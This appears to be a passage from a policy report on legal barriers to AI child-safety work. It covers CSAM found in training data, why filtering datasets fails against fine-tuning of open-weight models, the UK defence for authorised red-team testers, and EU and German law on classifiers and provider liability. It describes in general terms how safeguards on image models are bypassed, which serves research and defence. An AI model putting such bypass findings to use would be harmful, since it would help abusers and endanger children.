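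Pfefferkorn urged NCMEC to replace the single checkbox with more specific options. NCMEC answered that it was early in a multi-year effort to modernise the reporting system, but that the quality of reports would always depend on the information companies chose to enter. Amazon could have explained its reports in the form's free-text box, and NCMEC had known for about a year that the checkbox was ambiguous.

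The full-year figures in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) separate the different meanings:

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in training data, reported by others | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM with uploaded images and text prompts | Over 30,000 |
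| Users altering CSAM with AI tools, without prompts | Over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming through chat | About 3,000 |
| Link to AI unclear | Over 133,000 |

Pfefferkorn had concluded in January that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". The table supports this only if one counts just the 7,000 reports of users who generated or possessed it. Including users who altered abuse images or tried to generate new ones raises the figure to about 182,000. These figures don't measure how many images exist, because someone who runs an open-weight model at home may never come to the attention of a company that files reports.

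McNulty had told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon made only "a handful of reports" about training data, which seems inconsistent with the later figure of over 12,000. Google and OpenAI said that they had found and reported possible CSAM in their training data. Anthropic said that it searches its training data but has not reported any such material from it.

### The LAION-5B dataset

The risk had been public since December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported likely CSAM in LAION-5B, a public dataset of over five billion links to web images, with captions. Developers train on it by downloading the linked images, so a company could acquire illegal files without anyone there choosing them.

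LAION, the German nonprofit that published the dataset, had already tried to filter out CSAM using hashes of known images and keyword matching, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. After Thiel's report LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it released a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and the Stanford researchers. But developers had already trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, and those early models remain popular with people who make abuse images.

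Companies slowly became more careful. David Rust-Smith of Thorn told Bloomberg in January 2026 that many more companies, including "some of the biggest players", had asked for help cleaning datasets over the previous year. Amazon did not use Thorn's tools on its training data. Thiel warned that companies still prioritize gathering data quickly far above checking it, and that there are "always some errors" when they search for CSAM.

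### What a hash scan cannot find

An image can match a list only after someone has found and reported it and an analyst has confirmed what it shows. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list that companies use. By the end of 2025 the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, which NCMEC shared with 78 companies. Loosening the matching threshold helps find altered copies of listed images, but an image that nobody has reported would match only by accident.

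Hash matching is still useful because offenders share the same files repeatedly. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years, and more than half of the images that companies submitted in 2025 were duplicates. But Amazon's 4,376 confirmed files are only the known material that its scan found, so they are weak evidence of how many unlisted images stayed in the training data.

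Finding those images would require a classifier. The confirmed files would make good training examples because they come from the same kind of web data that Amazon will scan next. But the legal protection for files that a company reports and preserves probably does not cover training on them, though it plausibly covers having people check a match first.

Kale and colleagues describe a possible partial exception. In certain cases, companies may be allowed to train detection tools on embeddings (numerical summaries of an image's content) extracted from CSAM detected on their own platforms.

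### Does removing the images work?

An image model trained without any CSAM might still be able to generate it by combining what it has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. Child safety groups therefore recommend removing pictures of children from datasets that contain adult sexual content. The previous section described early results from Elissa Redmiles. She and her co-authors tested this approach in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses*, again using a child wearing glasses as the stand-in.

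They began by comparing more than 20 automated ways to detect children in captioned pictures. The best method combined a model that answers questions about images with a list of 556 words and symbols associated with children. It found 93.9% of the children in a sample from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. In LAION-Face, a larger collection of pictures containing faces, it found only 87.3%. After filtering, an estimated 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face.

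The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each collection, keeping the other training conditions the same. They wrote 900 prompts for a child wearing glasses, varying the style and the words for the child, and paid people to judge whether the resulting images showed such a child.

The researchers mainly measured how many attempts a user would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The filtered CC3M model needed 12 attempts, a success rate of about 23% per attempt, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed nine. When the researchers had a language model improve the prompts automatically, the numbers fell to nine and seven, so the filtering would do little to hinder someone determined to get an image.

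Filtering raised the average apparent age of the children in the successful pictures from about seven and a half to about 15. Since offenders differ in the ages they seek, a filtered model could be less useful to some of them. The researchers concluded that filtering gives limited protection to models that people can only use through a company's service.

The researchers found that filtering did not protect open-weight models. They fine-tuned the filtered models, or trained them further, on 1,000 pictures of children, which took 16 minutes on one graphics processor. Afterwards, the CC3M model needed just one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no more. The average apparent age also fell to between 10 and 11. In a separate test, the researchers used eight photographs to adapt models to generate a particular child, and filtering made no significant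 difference.

The researchers also simulated a perfect detector by testing an existing version of Stable Diffusion on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. Prompts alone never produced the character. After the model was fine-tuned on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 attempts showed it wearing glasses. Perfect removal can therefore stop people who only write prompts, but not those who can retrain the model.

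Stricter filtering also has drawbacks. An earlier team that removed all images of people from its training data could not get its model to generate people, and few companies would sell an image generator with that limitation. A filter meant to remove images of children removed 27.2% of CC3M, and most of the removed images contained no children. Filtering out children also made playgrounds harder to generate with the LAION-Face model and made the women generated from the prompt "mother" look older.

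It is unclear how far these results apply to real abuse images. Glasses are a much simpler addition to a picture than sexual conduct, so images that combine children with sexual conduct might be harder for a model to generate. But commercial developers train on far larger datasets, in which a filter of the same accuracy would leave many more pictures of children. The researchers could not lawfully test which effect is larger.

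### The research still to do

Kale and colleagues list 15 open problems in AI and child safety, several of which start from this gap. One is whether a developer could remove enough material, perhaps 99.9%, to guarantee that a model cannot depict abuse. In their experiment with blond people and glasses, models combined the two reliably only above a critical amount of training data, so a sufficiently thorough filter might leave too few examples for a model to learn from. But the critical amount may differ for abuse images.

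Companies that discover CSAM in a dataset after training on it, as developers who had used LAION-5B did, must also decide what to do with the model. In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a summary of the agenda, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" but say it is prohibitively expensive. Cheaper "unlearning" methods try to erase a concept from a finished model, but clever prompts can bring it back. Outsiders who want to check whether a model's training data included CSAM face a legal obstacle, because current techniques for extracting training data involve prompting the model for the illegal images.

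Making open-weight models resist harmful fine-tuning is difficult for a similar reason. Researchers have built models that lose their abilities when someone retrains them for a forbidden task, but the methods often require examples of that task. Kale and colleagues want researchers to develop versions of these methods that do not need the illegal material. They also ask AI companies to arrange limited, secure access to that material through hotlines and the police, and ask governments to let vetted institutions test what models can generate.

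## The United Kingdom's legal defence for authorised testers

In April 2026 the United Kingdom passed a law that lets ministers protect approved testers from prosecution when they check whether an AI model can generate child abuse images. The US Congress has not done the same. But the protection depends on further regulations, and the British government appears neither to have made any nor to have opened a public consultation on them, so no company can rely on the defence yet.

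### The law before the Act

British law on generated images is stricter than American law. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make or distribute an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" (an image that appears to be a photograph) of a child. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 prohibits possessing certain other sexual images of children, such as drawings. Neither law requires a real child, so a British tester could not use the American argument that the image shows no real child.

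Under the older laws, a person charged with possession can argue that she had a legitimate reason, and Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have protection for their official work. But there is no general "legitimate reason" defence for making an image, and a tester who prompts a generator until it produces an abuse image has made one. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for such images, and so cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. Hanson was promoting a bill and had reason to stress the problem it solves, but a company's lawyers could hardly approve a test that the department responsible for policing had described in those terms.

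The risk grew in February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force new offences of creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent. Testers can avoid committing these offences by using pictures of adults who consent, but they cannot do the same with images of children.

### The offence on image generators

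Offenders often take an ordinary open-weight model and train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the resulting models. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Although the images from such a model were illegal in Britain, the model itself was legal.

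Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply "a thing" for creating child abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A British company can commit the offence abroad, and its directors are also liable if they consented or connived.

The factsheet says the offence is not aimed at AI developers. The wording mostly supports this, because the developer of a general-purpose image generator has not made or adapted it "for use for" creating abuse images, even if some customers misuse it. But a company might still commit the offence if it retrained its own model on real abuse images to test its safeguards, because it would be adapting the model to create such images.

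The section has its own defences, including one for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The wording does not limit this defence to the police, so a company could argue that safety testing prevents crime. But the company would have to prove this in court after being charged, which a defence for authorised testers is meant to avoid.

### How the testing defence works

Section 111 allows the Secretary of State (in practice, the Home Secretary) to make regulations that give authorised people a defence to listed offences, but it does not itself protect anyone. The defence would cover acts "in the course of, or in connection with" testing done to investigate whether someone has made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or to find out whether a technology can be used that way. An ordinary developer would be testing for the second purpose.

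Section 112 lists the offences. Those for England and Wales fall into four groups, and there are similar lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

| Material | Offences the defence can cover |
|---|---|
| Child abuse | Making, distributing or possessing indecent photographs or pseudo-photographs; possessing other prohibited images; making, possessing or supplying an image generator; possessing a "paedophile manual" |
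| Extreme pornography | Possessing extreme images; possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation |
| Intimate images without consent | Sharing a real image; creating or requesting a fake image of an adult |
| Obscene or indecent material in general | Publishing an obscene article; sending indecent messages over a public network |

The first version of the bill covered only tests for child abuse images. The government widened it in November 2025, and Hanson's letter cites advice on grooming techniques as an example of what testers could now look for. Chatbots can produce such advice as easily as image generators produce pictures. The Act also extends the offence on manuals to guidance on creating abuse images, and a red team's record of the prompts that defeated a safeguard might count as such guidance.

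The list omits some relevant crimes, such as the same Act's offence of possessing pornography in which a performer is, or pretends to be, under 16, which might cover a realistic generated image. However, that offence has its own defence of legitimate reason, and ministers can add to the list by regulation.

The Act does not specify who may become an authorised tester. When Hanson introduced the defence in the House of Lords, he spoke of AI developers and "public safety organisations", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, which the Home Office wrote that month, adds that the minister could authorise officials in the Home Office or another department. The text does not exclude universities, so a minister could authorise an independent academic to test an open-weight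 model without asking its developer. Pfefferkorn's proposal for the United States would not allow this.

The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, let the minister suspend or withdraw it, and charge testers fees to cover the cost of the scheme. They may also create new offences for breaking the conditions, punishable only by a fine. According to the memorandum, the government wanted some criminal sanction in case an authorised tester failed "substantially" to follow the safety rules. The memorandum doesn't settle whether a tester who breaks a condition would also lose the defence and face prosecution for the images themselves. Companies will want to know this before they apply, because prosecution for the images would be a far more serious threat than a fine.

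Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but will not vote on individual authorisations. The Home Office argued that it needs to be able to revise the conditions promptly because they will be technical and the technology changes quickly. This is reasonable, but the Act therefore leaves undecided almost everything a company's lawyers would ask about: who qualifies, how to store and destroy the images, who may see them, and how long an authorisation lasts.

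### What is in force

The Act received Royal Assent and became law on 29 April 2026. Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June, which gave the minister the power to make regulations but did not give testers a defence. As of late August, the offence on image generators had no starting date. *Crime and Policing Act*, a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF, also warns that the Act is "not fully in force".

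For now, a company that generates an abuse image in a test has no more protection than it had before the Act. Its position is worse in one respect, because section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which also took effect on 29 June, makes an organisation guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. If a head of safety commits an offence by running an unauthorised test, the company is guilty too.

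### Permission or obligation

Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who campaigns on children's safety online, accepted that testers needed a defence but thought one would achieve little alone. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, an amendment she proposed in November 2025 would have required every online service, including generative AI models, to assess the risk of being used to create child abuse images. A service that found a risk would have had to agree on remedies with Ofcom, or with the National Crime Agency if Ofcom did not regulate it. The agency could have fined services up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

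Kidron withdrew that version and returned with a stricter one in March 2026. It added deadlines of two working days to report a risk and 14 days to agree on remedies, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Second Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026). In the debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), Kidron called the testing defence "permission, not obligation". Lord Russell of Liverpool argued that models designed for abuse were only a small part of the problem and that general-purpose models did most of the damage. Another peer pointed out that a legal duty to assess the risk would help parents who sued for damages.

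The government had objected in November that the duty would burden Ofcom and the National Crime Agency and overlap with the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's main law on internet platforms. Lord Clement-Jones replied that Parliament had designed that law before generative AI was widespread, and that Ofcom had been ambiguous about whether it covered stand-alone chatbots. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records that Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservative opposition, objected that companies would be assessing themselves, and that the amendment set no standard for a good assessment and no clear penalty for a superficial one.

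Davies's objection is strong because the amendment required an assessment but not a test. A company could have complied by describing its filters in a document, without anyone trying to get past them. Until the testing regulations exist, a company that wants to test its filters cannot lawfully do so for images.

The Home Office minister asked Kidron to withdraw the amendment in favour of a government proposal to bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act. Kidron replied that officials had told her that day the proposal would cover only chatbots. The government's proposal became law as section 248, but Kidron's duty did not. The section's final wording is broader than she feared, letting ministers extend the Act's duties on illegal content, including risk assessment, to any internet service that can generate AI content. Ofcom could then issue guidance on what a proper assessment involves,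 which would answer Davies. The wording covers an image generator on a company's website but probably not a model downloaded and run at home.

This too is only a power to make regulations. The government must report to Parliament on its progress by 31 December 2026 unless it has published draft regulations by then. Without regulations, a company that does not want to know about its model's weaknesses can choose not to apply for authorisation.

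### Keeping the images to train a classifier

A successful test produces the kind of example needed to train a classifier, and the example comes from the model that the classifier will guard. It is doubtful, however, that an authorised tester could use that example for training. The defence covers acts connected with testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, and training a classifier has a different purpose. A classifier also creates no material, so it is not the kind of technology that section 111 allows people to test.

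The bill's history weakly supports the same reading. According to the memorandum, the original clause expressly covered "the retention of information" in connection with tests, but section 111 omits those words. The government never said it removed them to stop companies from keeping images, and "in connection with" is broad enough to cover some storage. A tester could probably keep an image long enough to document a failure and check the repair, but it is harder to argue that she could keep 10,000 images as a training set. Hanson told the Lords that the defence would help companies "design out harmful outputs", which suggests that he expected them to use the results somehow. The regulations could settle the question.

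A developer would gain a lot even if it were allowed only to test. It could run its whole product, including the filters, and count how often an illegal image got through, which no proxy can measure. It might also train a filter on the text of the prompts that produced illegal images, without keeping the images.

Demand for image classifiers is about to grow in Britain. In November 2026 Ofcom finalised rules that would require large platforms to detect child abuse material in public posts, including material nobody has seen before (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Platforms will need classifiers to comply, but the testing defence would not let them collect abuse images from the internet or a hotline to build one. They will probably have to rely on specialists that already have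 access to such images through partners.

### Companies with staff or servers in the United States

The defence applies only to offences under UK law. Suppose an American company obtains authorisation, and a tester in its London office prompts a model running on servers in Virginia. If the model produces an abuse image, the image exists in Virginia before it reaches London. US federal prosecutors could treat the company as possessing or transporting it, and a British minister's permission would be no defence. The same problem arises if the London office emails the image to an engineer in California.

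To stay protected, the company would have to copy the model to Britain, run the tests and store the images there, and keep the images away from its American staff. Any engineers repairing the model in the United States would receive only success rates and written descriptions. Thorn's engineers already find a similar arrangement slow. Moving a company's most valuable model abroad for testing also creates a security risk.

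Alternatively, the British government could do the testing itself, since the minister can authorise officials. A company could lend a government team a copy of its model to run on British servers, and the team could report how often the safeguards failed without sending back any images. The company would learn whether its model was unsafe, but it would have no images to train a better safeguard with.

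## European Union data protection law and Germany's criminal code

A lab in the European Union that collects examples of harm must comply with both data protection law and criminal law. Data protection law applies to any example that identifies a person and is largely the same in every member state. Criminal law bans some content outright and differs more between countries.

Suppose a lab in Munich is building a classifier to recognise extremist content. It wants to train on 10,000 real extremist posts from social media and a sample of conversations in which people asked the lab's chatbot for something harmful. Data protection law is a bigger obstacle for this lab than Germany's strict laws on Nazi propaganda.

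### A lawful basis for the data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an organisation handles information about an identifiable person. Deleting usernames from public posts would not exempt the posts, because anyone could paste a sentence from one into a search engine and find the author. Fines for serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

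Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lab to have one of six lawful bases for processing personal data: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task or a legitimate interest. Few extremists would consent to a lab using their data. A lab could ask its chatbot users for consent, but those who had asked for help with a crime would probably refuse more often than others, so the sample would include too few of the conversations the lab needs most.

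The remaining legal basis is legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained how it applies to AI models in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. A developer must have a lawful and specific interest, must need the personal data to pursue it, and must show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The Board gives the example of an AI system that detects fraudulent content, so an extremism classifier would very likely meet the first requirement.

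The second step is harder, because the lab would have to explain why synthetic posts would not be enough. It could argue that real posts contain slang, misspellings and coded references that synthetic posts written by a language model may lack. The lab could support this argument with a small experiment in which it trains a model on synthetic posts and counts how many real ones the model misses.

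At the third step, the lab has to consider what people could reasonably expect. Someone who posts in public expects strangers to read the post, but may not expect them to train software on it. A chatbot user may expect a safety review if the privacy notice clearly describes one. Removing names, restricting access and letting people opt out would improve the lab's case.

Doing the work abroad would not exempt a lab from the GDPR, which applies to EU-based companies wherever they process the data and to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. If the lab sends posts to a labelling contractor in Kenya, it needs both a contract that binds the contractor to its instructions and a legal safeguard for the export, usually a set of standard clauses from the European Commission.

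### Political opinions, religion and sexuality

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of data that reveals political opinions, which extremist posts do almost by definition. The ban also covers data on religion, ethnic origin, health, sex life and sexual orientation. To process such data, a lab needs both a lawful basis under Article 6 and one of the ten exceptions in Article 9.

In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data as a single block, the ban on processing sensitive data applies to the whole block, even if only one item is sensitive. An AI lab that collects posts this way therefore cannot set the sensitive ones aside and rely on Article 6 of the GDPR for the rest.

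One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". The court reads it narrowly and asks whether the person deliberately chose to show the information to the general public. That would often include a post from an open account, but not one in a members-only group. The exception also doesn't cover what extremists reveal about other people. If a post names a teacher and reveals that he is gay, the exception doesn't apply, because the teacher did not publish that fact himself. The lab can delete his name, but it must process the post to do so.

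Another exception, in Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, allows researchers to use sensitive data for scientific research without consent if they need it and their interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. They must anonymise the data as soon as the research allows. The law does not limit the exception to universities, but a product team building a filter for sale might not count as doing research.

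EU governments are negotiating changes to the GDPR that would clarify what counts as scientific research. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May 2026, allows scientific research to have a commercial aim. The work should still be independent and follow ethical standards, and it would not qualify just because a company calls it research. By that standard, the Munich lab would have a better case if it published its methods and results.

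In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne took a more lenient view of AI training, refusing to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of its adult users in Germany. The court accepted Meta's legitimate interest and held that the ban on sensitive data about third parties took effect only once someone asked for removal. But it ruled in an urgent procedure about a vast general dataset that included sensitive data incidentally, whereas the Munich lab would be choosing posts because of their politics.

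The conversations are harder to justify than the posts, since the users did not make them public, but they would also contain the lab's best near-misses. A user who asks how to leave a neo-Nazi group reveals something about his politics, and one who asks whether a threat against a gay bar sounds serious may reveal her sexuality. A cautious lab would discard both conversations. Its classifier might then learn to block people asking for help, as the fraud filter without near-misses blocked the worried bank customers. Nobody appears to have measured how often data protection law causes this in real classifiers.

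### Data about crimes, and how long to keep it

Some of the posts will be criminal under German law, so Article 10 of the GDPR may apply. It allows only official authorities, and those authorised by a specific law, to process data on criminal convictions and offences. It is uncertain whether an extremist post counts as such data when nobody has accused its author of anything. Article 10 more clearly applies if the lab labels the post "incitement, section 130" of the Criminal Code and stores the label with the account name, because the lab would then be keeping a list of suspects. The research exception in section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act covers sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR but does not mention data about crimes.

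The lab can reduce this risk by keeping the labels separate from anything that identifies the author, and by labelling what a post does ("calls for violence") instead of the crime it might constitute, which works equally well for training a classifier.

The GDPR lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, with no fixed period, although researchers may keep it longer with suitable safeguards. The lab would have a good reason to keep the posts while it trains and tests the classifier, but a weaker one to keep them for years in case extremists change their vocabulary and it wants to compare versions. It might keep only a small test set, or have a language model paraphrase the posts and delete the originals. Even if the lab paraphrases the posts, the law still applies when it collects the originals.

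People can also object to the use of their data or ask the lab to delete it. Researchers can refuse a deletion that would seriously impair their work, but a commercial lab might not qualify for this exception. Deleting a post from the dataset is easy, but ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that objecting does little once a developer has trained a model, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. In practice, the lab would leave the post out when it next trained the classifier.

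The finished classifier may itself contain personal data. Under the Board's 2024 opinion, a model is anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, through an attack or ordinary use, is insignificant. A classifier that returns only a score would probably meet this test more easily than a chatbot that can repeat its training text.

If the lab trained the classifier on unlawfully collected data, the authorities could fine the lab and order it to delete the dataset or even the model. But if the classifier is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its use, and the Board says the earlier breach should not affect that use. The opinion helps developers who work with ordinary personal data, but it does not analyse Article 9, which matters most for a dataset of political extremism.

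### The AI Act's permission to correct bias

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, allows the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias.

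A filter on a chatbot is probably not high-risk, so the original permission would not have helped the Munich lab. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and models, as part of a package of amendments called the "digital omnibus". The Commission also wanted a looser standard than strict necessity. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the member states restored the strict standard in their negotiating position.

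An extended permission would let the lab check whether its classifier blocks ordinary posts about prayer more often when Muslims write them than when Christians do, and then correct the difference. But the lab could not use the permission to gather the 10,000 extremist posts, because teaching a classifier to recognise extremism is not the same as correcting its bias.

### The digital omnibus

The AI half of the omnibus was adopted on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The data half, which would amend the GDPR, is still a proposal. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 and must then negotiate a common text with the member states.

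According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the member states want a new Article 88 bis stating that developers may process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest when they build or run an AI system. People would keep the right to object. Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, but its use for AI training is legally disputed.

The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, regards the article as far more than a clarification. According to noyb's *AI*, the article would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", including data that people entered decades ago, and its supposed safeguards only repeat existing duties. KIberblick reads the text as still requiring developers to weigh their interest against people's rights. The May draft supports this milder reading, since it would not allow processing where a person's rights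 outweigh the developer's interest. Even on that reading, a company would start from a stronger position than it has today.

Under the May draft, the weighing of interests would also include the benefit to society of processing that aims at "accurate and safe outputs". The Munich lab could cite such a passage to justify using ordinary personal data for safety work.

The proposal offers much less for sensitive data. According to KIberblick, it would allow such data only if it got into a training set incidentally. A developer that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This would help a company that trains a general chatbot on billions of web pages, but not a lab that deliberately collects extremist posts. The May draft explicitly excluded cases in which the developer needs the sensitive data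 for its purpose. It also excluded sensitive data that a company collects through users' prompts, which would rule out the lab's conversations as well.

Another change could help the lab if it bought posts from a platform. According to KIberblick, a new Article 25a would treat pseudonymised data (data with names replaced by codes) as not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. But a recipient could often identify people from their public posts by searching for the text, so the change would be more useful for private messages that a platform had carefully edited.

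Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, but Noyb lists Germany as a supporter of the AI article. Both may be right, because the German objections that Rudl and KIberblick describe are about cookie rules, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training.

### Banned symbols, incitement and abuse images

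The German criminal code restrains different acts for different kinds of content, and its exceptions vary just as much.

| Section | Main acts it prohibits | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 86a (symbols of banned organisations, such as the swastika) | Distributing the symbols or using them in public; making or stocking items for that purpose | Civic education, opposing unconstitutional movements, art, science, research, teaching, news reporting and similar purposes |
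| 130 (incitement to hatred) | Inciting hatred or violence against a group; distributing such content; publicly denying the Holocaust or glorifying Nazi rule | The same as for 86a, except for the basic offence of inciting hatred or violence |
| 184b (sexual content involving children under 14) | Distributing, obtaining or possessing it, including realistic images of events that never happened | Lawful state tasks, tasks agreed with a competent state authority, and official or professional duties |

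Sections 86a and 130 mostly concern public conduct. A lab that stores extremist posts on its own server and trains a classifier on them is neither using the symbols publicly nor distributing them. Giving the posts to a few employees or one contractor is probably not distribution either. The lab can also do red teaming, since a tester who gets the chatbot to write an essay denying the Holocaust has not published it, and the lab can add the essay to its training data.

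The lab would need the exception to publish the dataset for other developers to use. The exception depends on purpose, not the type of institution, and blocking Nazi propaganda fits the purpose of opposing unconstitutional movements. But a public download link would also serve people who want the propaganda. Giving the data only to researchers who apply for it would be safer.

German law also protects many of the examples a classifier needs that resemble propaganda but are not. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice acquitted a man who had sold goods showing crossed-out or smashed swastikas, because they clearly expressed opposition to Nazism. The lab may collect such pictures, along with history lessons and news reports, to teach its classifier to distinguish propaganda from criticism.

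Section 184b is much stricter. It makes even private possession an offence and has no exception for research as such. The lab might argue that its safety staff have a "professional duty" to handle abuse images, but a company probably cannot make possession lawful by adding it to a job description. An agreement with a state authority looks more promising, if the lab can find an authority willing to sign. The agreement might allow the lab to hold images that a classifier needs, or even images from a test.

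Section 184b of Germany's criminal code allows investigators to use generated, fictional abuse images in criminal cases when other methods would be hopeless or much more difficult. Police use such images to gain entry to closed forums. Developers have no similar exception, and Germany has no equivalent of the British defence for authorised testers.

### When a provider is liable for its users' images

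Under German law, weak safeguards may also expose an AI provider to prosecution. If a user generates child abuse images with a company's model, the person legally responsible for the company may be guilty of aiding the crime. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, January 2026) examines when this could happen. The paper is particularly relevant to a lab in Munich because two public prosecutors from Bavaria's central office for cybercrime were on the paper's legal team.

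The two prosecutors worked with two legal scholars and two computer scientists. The computer scientists wrote a basic scenario in which a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and deliberately generates realistic abuse images. They then varied 11 of its features, such as the model's purpose, how its developer published it, its terms of use and its safeguards. The prosecutors and the scholars analysed the scenarios separately under the criminal code. The computer scientists compared the two sets of answers, and the group discussed the differences until the legal experts agreed.

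In the basic scenario, the user is the main offender. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting, but only if they acted with intent. Foreseeing that someone might use the model for abuse images and accepting that risk counts as intent, but carelessness alone does not. German criminal law punishes only people, not companies, so the defendant would be a company's legal representative, an independent developer or a researcher.

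Most of the features mattered because they could help to prove or disprove that intent:

- **Safeguards.** If state-of-the-art measures reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates, a conviction for aiding is unlikely. Missing or outdated measures may suggest that the provider knowingly accepted the risk.
- **Terms of use.** A clause that forbids users to make abuse images does not protect the provider. It may even count against the provider, as evidence that he foresaw the danger.
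- **Purpose.** A model whose stated purpose includes nudity makes intent easier to prove.
- **Expertise.** An experienced developer can less plausibly say that he trusted nobody would misuse the model.
- **Later changes.** If someone else modifies the model and republishes it, liability shifts mainly to that person, although the original developer may still be at risk.

A provider that stores users' images is not automatically liable for them, but must remove illegal ones quickly after learning of them. A provider that knowingly sells user data containing abuse images may be a principal offender in distributing them. Hosting the data abroad may not prevent prosecution, because German prosecutors can pursue these offences even if they happened abroad and involved no Germans.

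Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also argue that safeguards must be state of the art when the user gets access to the model. A hosted model must meet this standard at every request, and an open-weight model at each download, which may come years after publication. A researcher who released a carefully protected model in 2024 and left it in a permanent archive could therefore be at greater risk each year as better safeguards appear elsewhere. They advise developers to prefer hosted models, and researchers to release models in stages and use archives that allow removal.

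This reading of the law gives providers a strong reason to build good safeguards. The paper recommends measures including clean training data, refusal training, red teaming and monitoring after release, but it does not discuss whether a red team may lawfully generate the images that the safeguards are meant to prevent. Under section 184b, a tester who succeeds in generating one will normally possess an illegal image. A provider can therefore face legal risk both for having weak safeguards and for testing them thoroughly. Providers can test with lawful proxies instead, but they cannot be sure that a court would accept the results as state of the art.

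No court has tested this analysis. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against an AI provider, and they acknowledge that other experts might disagree with them. They cite a precedent from 1998, when a Munich court gave the head of the German branch of CompuServe, an early internet provider, a two-year suspended sentence because customers had accessed child abuse images through its service. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year, but providers had no legal certainty until new legislation in 2007. A prosecution of an AI provider might also fail and still frighten other developers for years.

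### The revised EU directive on child sexual abuse

EU law sets minimum standards for these national offences. On 22 June 2026, negotiators agreed on a new version of the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Once the EU formally adopts it, member states will have time to change their own laws.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026) lists the main changes for AI. Every member state will have to criminalise designing, adapting, distributing or supplying AI systems "built specifically" to generate CSAM. Possessing generated CSAM or manuals that help people commit abuse will also be a crime. The old directive let member states exempt people who made realistic fictional images only for their own use. ECPAT, an international network against child exploitation, notes in *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead* that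 the new definition covers generated material even when someone makes it for personal use.

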